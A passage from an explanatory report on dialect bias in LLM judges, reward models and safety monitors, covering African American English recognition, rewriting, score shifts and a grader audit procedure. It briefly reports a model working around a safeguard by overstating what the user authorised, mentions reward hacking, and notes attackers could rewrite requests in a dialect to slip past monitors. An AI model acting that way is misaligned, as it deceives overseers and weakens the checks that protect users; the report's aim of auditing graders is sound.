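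A model told to excuse AAE also has to recognize it. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked models to find five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. They used macro F1, which penalizes both missed features and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect score. With prompts the models wrote for themselves, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it could reason first and 0.69 when it couldn't, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. With prompts that people had edited, about half of the features Gemini reported when it couldn't reason first weren't there. A grader that made this error could excuse real mistakes as dialect.

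The numbers are rough because only one linguist labelled the excerpts and each feature appeared in just 11 to 30 of them. Recognising African American English may not be enough, since the reasoning version of Gemini was the best at finding it but used it least when continuing the conversations. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which asking a model to match the user's dialect increased stereotyping.

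A debiasing prompt is worth trying, but developers need to test it on matched pairs with their own model and rubric. It is most likely to work when the model interprets a text correctly but still marks it down for its dialect.

### Rewriting the text first

A system could convert every text into SAE before judging it. If both halves of a matched pair become the same text, a judge with no randomness has to give them the same score. However, any mistake in the conversion will carry over into the judgment.

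The available tests cover question answering, not grading or moderation. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues told models from 2024 to rephrase each ReDial problem in Standard English before solving it. This generally improved results on both SAE and AAE problems, but the models still did worse on the rephrased AAE problems than on the original SAE ones. Their responses were also longer, which made them more expensive.

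Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, added a check. One prompt asks a model to rewrite the user's question in SAE, using a short description of the dialect. Another asks for an answer based on a privacy policy. The model then compares that answer with the original question and can send it back for revision, up to twice. These are GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores on one of the two datasets:

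| Setup | SAE | Lowest of five dialects | Largest gap between varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.394 | 0.301 | 0.093 |
| Question with worked examples | 0.605 | 0.547 | 0.058 |
| Rewriting and checking | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.025 |
| Rewriting, checking and worked examples | 0.611 | 0.592 | 0.019 |

The gap narrowed a lot, but scores on SAE questions also rose by about 0.2, so most of the gain in accuracy is unrelated to dialect. The conditions also favored rewriting, because the dialect questions came from Multi-VALUE, and undoing its rules is probably easier than interpreting what a person wrote. The team also reported the five dialects with the lowest baseline scores, some of which would probably have scored higher by chance on a second try. With DeepSeek-R1 and worked examples, however, the system lowered the SAE score from 0.581 to 0.533 and widened the largest gap from 0.064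 to 0.073.

Checking the answer against the original question seems to help. Averaged over all the dialects, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 after rewriting alone and 0.59 after the check. Klisura and colleagues take this as evidence that a single translation misses nuances, though a second attempt might help with any question, in dialect or not. The check changed 23% of the answers. Of those changes, 63% fixed an error and 24% introduced one, or about 15 answers fixed and 6 broken per 100 questions.

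Rewriting is riskier for a grader, because it has to grade the text itself. A model that rewrites a student's explanation might supply a missing step or correct a wrong one. If the system rewrote only dialect answers, those students would get editing that SAE writers with equally messy answers wouldn't. In the mathematics study, even a human editor who meant to change one grammatical feature nearly reversed a student's claim.

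The steering study also objects to translation on principle, arguing that it erases a dialect instead of reducing the bias against it, and Klisura and colleagues worry that their own method could reinforce dominant norms. These objections are weaker when the SAE version is used only for scoring and the writer's own words stay unchanged. They are strong when the dialect is part of the work, as in a short story whose narrator speaks AAE, because a judge that reads only the SAE version can't give credit for the voice.

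### Keeping the meaning that only the dialect carries

All of these remedies treat some differences between two texts as irrelevant, but a difference that looks like style sometimes changes the meaning. For example, the annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) treats habitual "be" as a sign that an event recurs. SAE has no verb form that marks only recurrence, so a careful rewriter has to add a word such as "usually" or "always".

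Suppose a helpline uses a model to sort messages by urgency. "He be hitting me" means that the hitting happens repeatedly, while "he hitting me" normally means that it is happening now. If a program rewrites both as "he is hitting me", the helpline can't tell which writer is being hit now, which is what it most needs to know.

Rewriting dialect into standard English can also change the answer to a math problem. Lin, Mao and colleagues list "half as much as he be runnin'" among the phrases that can lead models to misread a quantity. If a boy usually runs 6 miles a day but ran 10 yesterday, the phrase means half his usual distance, or 3 miles. A rewriter that produces "half as much as he was running" could lead the solver to answer 5.

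Even definitions written for research can lead to this mistake. A screening question in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023) describes habitual "be" as marking "continuously occurring or repeated actions". A model given that description could reasonably turn "John be running" into "John is running", which is continuous but not habitual.

Training for equal scores has a similar problem because it teaches a model to ignore any difference within a pair. Kondapally and colleagues trained on about 1,600 tweet pairs, 80% of the 2,019. A check by native speakers suggested that about 10% of the pairs differ in intent. If that rate holds for the training pairs, about 160 of them taught the model to ignore a real difference in meaning.

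An evaluation of any remedy therefore needs two numbers:

consistency = share of same-meaning pairs that get the same judgment

sensitivity = share of pairs whose meanings call for different judgments that get different judgments

A consistency test pairs "he be running" with "he usually runs", which means the same thing, while a sensitivity test pairs it with "he running", which means he is running now. A judge that gives every text a 3 has a consistency of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. The filter, trait and steering experiments measured how similar the judgments of matched texts became, but none of them included AAE pairs that differ only in a form like habitual "be". ReDial comes closer to testing sensitivity, because a solver that misunderstands "be runnin'" is likely to get the wrong answer.

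## What follows for AI graders used in oversight?

Developers use language models to check other language models, because people can't read millions of conversations or mark every test. If a grader misjudges a variety of English, people who write in it may be flagged too often or protected too little. The developer also gets a wrong impression of how its model behaves with them.

### Four jobs, and where dialect comes in

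AI graders have four main jobs, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has examples of the kind of work involved:

- Scoring outputs. One grader looks for reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task.
- Filtering training data. Anthropic cleans its data partly by classifying it.
- Watching conversations. An LLM grader read real cybersecurity sessions and decided which were purely defensive, so that Anthropic could count how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work.
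- Running safety evaluations. Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who gradually steers the newer model toward something harmful, and Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric.

Dialect can enter through the user's message, a document that someone quotes or pastes in, or the model's reply:

| Job | User message | Quoted document | Model reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring outputs | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
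| Filtering training data | In saved chats | Often, since the document is what the grader judges | In AI-written data, rarely |
| Watching conversations | Often | Sometimes | Rarely, unless the user asks for it |
| Running safety evaluations | Only if the designers include it | Only if the designers include it | Rarely |

Dialect poses less risk when a grader reads only the model's reply, because models mostly reply in standard English. The six open models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* preferred it even when the user wrote in African American English. If a model gives the same standard English reply to the dialect and standard versions of a question, the user's dialect can't affect the grade.

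Most graders also need the user's message. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found rare cases in which the model worked around a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. To catch an overstatement, a monitor has to compare the model's claim with what the user wrote. Suppose a user writes, "I been told you to delete them logs." In AAE, this means that the user gave the order a long time ago. A monitor that misread it as "I have been told" could conclude that the user was passing on someone else's order, and flag the model for acting without permission.

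A low score can also be correct. If a model misunderstands a question in AAE and gives a bad answer, the grader should mark the answer down, and the error is the model's. To test the grader alone, an evaluator has to keep the answer fixed and change only the dialect of the question.

Training-data filters are the most exposed to dialect errors, because they judge the dialect text directly. If the simulated users in a safety evaluation all write Standard American English, the results can't show how the model or its grader handles other dialects.

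### Has anyone tested this directly?

No one appears to have published a test of a conversation monitor, or of the grader in a safety evaluation, on matched pairs in two varieties of English. The closest studies are the image-prompt audit by Kim and colleagues, which included OpenAI's moderation service, and the refusal experiment by Haq and Saldías. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares training-data filters with guard models on the same sentences, but reports results by identity group and world region, not by dialect.

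Some developers test their models in languages other than English. Anthropic ran its single-message harmful requests in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Arabic, and pooled the results. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of Claude Fable 5.1's responses didn't help with the harm. If each language had the same number of prompts, one language could score 7 points below the rest and lower the pooled figure by only 1 point. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) describes a similar test, in which another model graded refusals in six languages. Neither developer lists any variety of English separately, though these two refusal tests don't show what the rest of the industry does.

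Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, summarizes a joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In several of these languages, the LLM judges' verdicts differed materially from those of human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

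### The same answers in 23 languages

The closest evidence on how language affects a grader's scores comes from *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four LLM judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 5.

The judges' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25, so language alone changed the score by about half a point. The reward models also gave high scores to Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and they scored English lowest. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models).

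The team then set a single cutoff for all languages, at the median score, and counted how many answers passed. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates was 43 percentage points on the hardest chat questions and 37 on safety questions. One of Skywork's reward models passed 23% of the safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model rejected an English answer that accepted the premise but passed the same answer in Ukrainian.

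Pairwise accuracy is a poor indicator of this. The Skywork model ranked the better of two safety answers higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, which looks like a modest difference. The paper reports accuracy above 90%, but only one of the eight evaluators averaged that high across the chat and safety questions. The main point still holds, because pass rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%.

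The scores are harder to interpret because the team translated the judges' instructions along with the answers. Some of the half-point difference could therefore come from the Hindi instructions rather than the Hindi answers. The reward models received no instructions, so this can't explain their results.

The evaluators also scored only the worse answer from each pair. A high score for a bad answer may mean that the evaluator scores all answers higher in that language, or that it missed the flaws in this one. Two results fit the second explanation. Missed flaws would pull scores toward the middle, and the reward models' scores were most spread out in English and least spread out in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. All eight evaluators were also less accurate in Hindi and Hebrew than in English. Scores for the better answers would help to separate the two explanations. If they were also higher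 in Hindi, the evaluators score all answers higher in that language, and if they were lower, misreading is more likely.

Newer judges showed the same pattern. The average safety score varied between languages by 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. The paper calls both frontier judges, but they are well behind the best models available now.

### English against another language

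Judges can behave differently when they see two languages together. In Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, a study led by a different Zhou, seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 languages, and the prompt told the judges not to consider the language. The team measured

English preference = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

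A judge that picks the right answer 90% of the time when that answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili has an English preference of 20 points.

When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers. When it was in the other language, Aya-Expanse still almost always preferred English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the other language, and some judges' preferences varied by language. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, explained only part of the bias.

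This doesn't necessarily contradict the 23-language study. A judge could give a Hindi answer 4 and an English answer 3 when it reads them separately, then choose the English one when it sees both. One study also scored only bad answers, while the other counted choices between good and bad ones. However, Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which judges scored individual answers lower in languages with less training data, which does conflict with the newer result. Whether judges score these languages higher or lower may depend on the quality of the answers, the instructions or the judges. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, a developer can't assume either direction applies to its own grader.

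### What carries over to dialects

Pairwise accuracy can hide a shift in scores that makes pass rates differ between African American English and Standard American English, by the same arithmetic as between Hindi and English.

A judge's generous scoring of Hindi is no reason to expect generous scoring of African American English (AAE). A judge is unlikely to mistake Hindi for badly written English, but it could easily mistake AAE for Standard American English (SAE) with errors. In the tests of reward models, SAE replies scored higher than replies converted to AAE by rule, and the direction of the gap varied for questions in AAE.

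The size of the shifts may not carry over either. A dialect version of a text uses the same script and most of the same words as the SAE version, and the judge's instructions can stay the same, so smaller shifts seem likely. However, a few of the gaps in earlier tests were large.

The obvious remedy, a separate cutoff for each language, is also harder to apply to dialects because the system must first identify the dialect. Zhou, Resck and colleagues did the equivalent for languages by subtracting each language's average offset from its scores, and the average gap in pass rates fell from 33 points to 12. But when they put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and 75% of the mislabelled prompts passed instead of the intended 50%.

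Telling African American English from Standard American English is harder than telling Hindi from English, because few markers belong to only one variety and people switch between varieties within a message. Using separate cutoffs for each variety would also mean holding people to different standards based on how they write, and many would object to that even if it made the errors more equal.

If a monitor can't tell harmful text from harmless text, moving its cutoff only trades missed harm for false flags. One measure of this ability is the chance that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Sabadin and colleagues tested a small guard model on hatred expressed without slurs, it scored 0.54 to 0.73 across 11 languages. It did worst in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

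### A small shift at a strict cutoff

Imagine a monitor that gives every message a harm score. The scores of harmless SAE messages follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the cutoff to flag the top 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If dialect shifts the scores of another variety, the share flagged is

share flagged = P(Z > 2.33 − shift)

where Z follows a standard bell curve and the shift is in standard deviations. With a shift of +0.3, the cutoff is only 2.03 standard deviations above that variety's average, so the monitor flags 2.1% of its harmless messages. With a shift of −0.3, it flags 0.4%.

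Now take a kind of harmful message that the monitor catches half the time in SAE. If its scores have the same spread and shift by the same amount, the results are:

| | No shift | Shift of +0.3 | Shift of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 1% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Harmful messages caught | 50% | 62% | 38% |

With the downward shift, the monitor misses 62 of every 100 harmful messages instead of 50, though it would look good in a report that covered only false flags. People who write in the affected variety get less protection from abuse, and an attacker could rewrite a request in that variety to improve the chance of getting it past the monitor. The Frontier Model Forum lists dialect among the things attackers may change to get around safeguards.

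A given shift in scores multiplies false flags by a larger factor when the cutoff is stricter. A shift of +0.3 multiplies false flags by 1.6 if the monitor normally flags 10% of harmless messages, by 2.1 if it flags 1%, and by 2.6 if it flags 0.1%. Monitors for rare events need strict cutoffs, because otherwise reviewers would get more false alarms than they could handle. The overall false-flag rate would hardly change, though, if few of the messages were in the variety whose scores shift.

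The flag rates in the image-prompt audit allow a rough check of whether a shift of 0.3 is realistic, although the audit's dialect was machine-made. For the classifier NSFW-T, the rise in false flags from SAE to AAE corresponds to a shift of about 0.55 standard deviations. The share of harmful prompts it flagged rose from 71.6% to 88.1%, a shift of about 0.61. Because these two shifts are similar, a single upward shift describes how this filter treated AAE fairly well. OpenAI's moderation service caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in AAE, a downward shift of about 0.09.

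The shift isn't always uniform. By the same calculation, NSFW-T's scores for Chicano English rose by 0.85 standard deviations for harmless prompts but only 0.14 for harmful ones. An evaluator who measured the shift only on harmful prompts would badly underestimate the false flags. The uniform-shift example shows why a small shift can matter, but it can't replace counting both false flags and missed harmful prompts.

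### Why more judges don't average it out

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. That works for errors the judges make independently. Suppose each judge's score for a text is

score = deserved score + shared shift + the judge's own error

Averaging the scores of many judges shrinks their independent errors toward zero, but it does not reduce an error they all share. If nine judges each score African American English (AAE) messages 0.3 points too high for harm, their average is also 0.3 points too high.

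Averaging can even make false flags less equal. Say that each judge's scores for harmless messages have a standard deviation of 1, and that any two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.4. The standard deviation of the nine-judge average is

√((1 + 8 × 0.4) / 9) = 0.68

The shift of 0.3 is now 0.44 standard deviations. If the developer resets the cutoff so that the panel flags 1% of harmless SAE messages, it flags about 3.0% of harmless messages in the shifted variety, compared with 2.1% for a single judge. The panel would probably catch more harm overall because its scores are less noisy, but messages in the shifted variety would make up a larger share of its false flags.

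Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

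All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. More complicated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

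Some of those "errors" may be reasonable answers, because people disagree about many sentences in the dataset. But the human labels were much less dependent on one another than the models' votes, so ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain everything. Kohli also used the dataset's answers to identify the best model, and a developer might not have such answers.

Asking the same model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from juries of a single Qwen3 model on a test of instruction following. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent either.

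Neither study tested dialect, but other evidence suggests that models share dialect errors too. All 19 models in Törnberg's experiment were less likely to call AAE writing professional, whichever company made them. If judges have opposite errors, those errors could partly cancel out, as they might for some of the image-prompt filters. A developer would have to measure each judge's errors before relying on this, and a panel balanced for AAE could still be unbalanced for Singapore English.

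### How to audit a grader

The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language and, where relevant, by dialect or script instead of as one aggregate score. It also recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language and cultural context. The brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, but the advice suits any grader. It doesn't explain how to run a dialect audit. A workable one could go like this:

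1. Write down what the grader should measure, and whether the form of the language is part of it. A monitor for threats should ignore missing verbs, but a test of formal SAE shouldn't.
2. Collect real messages from speakers of each variety, both harmful and harmless. Pay speakers who also know SAE to write the other half of each pair, and have different speakers check the meaning. Start some pairs from SAE and others from dialect, because rewriters tend to tidy whatever they are given.
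3. Change one part at a time. Put the user's message in dialect and keep the reply fixed, then do the same for a quoted document, and then for the reply.
4. Add controls. Score the same text twice to measure random variation, and include an SAE paraphrase, an SAE version with typos and a casual SAE version.
5. Run the grader with the prompt and cutoff it has in use. Count false flags and missed harm separately, or passes and failures if the grader scores quality.
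6. Publish the results for each variety, with the number of texts, the margin of error and how often the human raters disagreed.

The controls help show whether a gap comes from dialect, informality or unfamiliar spelling. Any of these could harm people who write in AAE, but the remedies would differ. The audit should also include some pairs that deserve different verdicts, such as "he be hitting me" and "he hitting me" for a monitor that ranks urgency.

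With pairwise judges, every comparison also needs to be run in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. If the SAE text always came first, part of the order effect would look like dialect bias.

Testing a grader with a strict cutoff takes many messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false flags from 1% to 2.1%, an evaluator would need about 1,900 harmless messages in each variety if the messages were unrelated. Matched pairs could reduce that to about 700, but only if dialect moved every score by the same amount. An average shift of 0.3 standard deviations is much easier to detect, requiring about 90 pairs if the gaps varied as much as the scores themselves. A small team could measure the average shift first and save the larger test for graders that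 show one, or for those where a mistake would be especially serious. The small test could miss a grader whose errors cancel out, so the team should look at the individual gaps as well as their average.

If the audit finds a shift, the team may need to change the grader, its prompt or its cutoff, and should then run the audit again. The team should also rerun the audit when it adopts a new grader, because a dialect result for the old grader wouldn't necessarily hold for the new one. Anthropic, for example, moved its reward-hacking grader to a newer model between two system cards.
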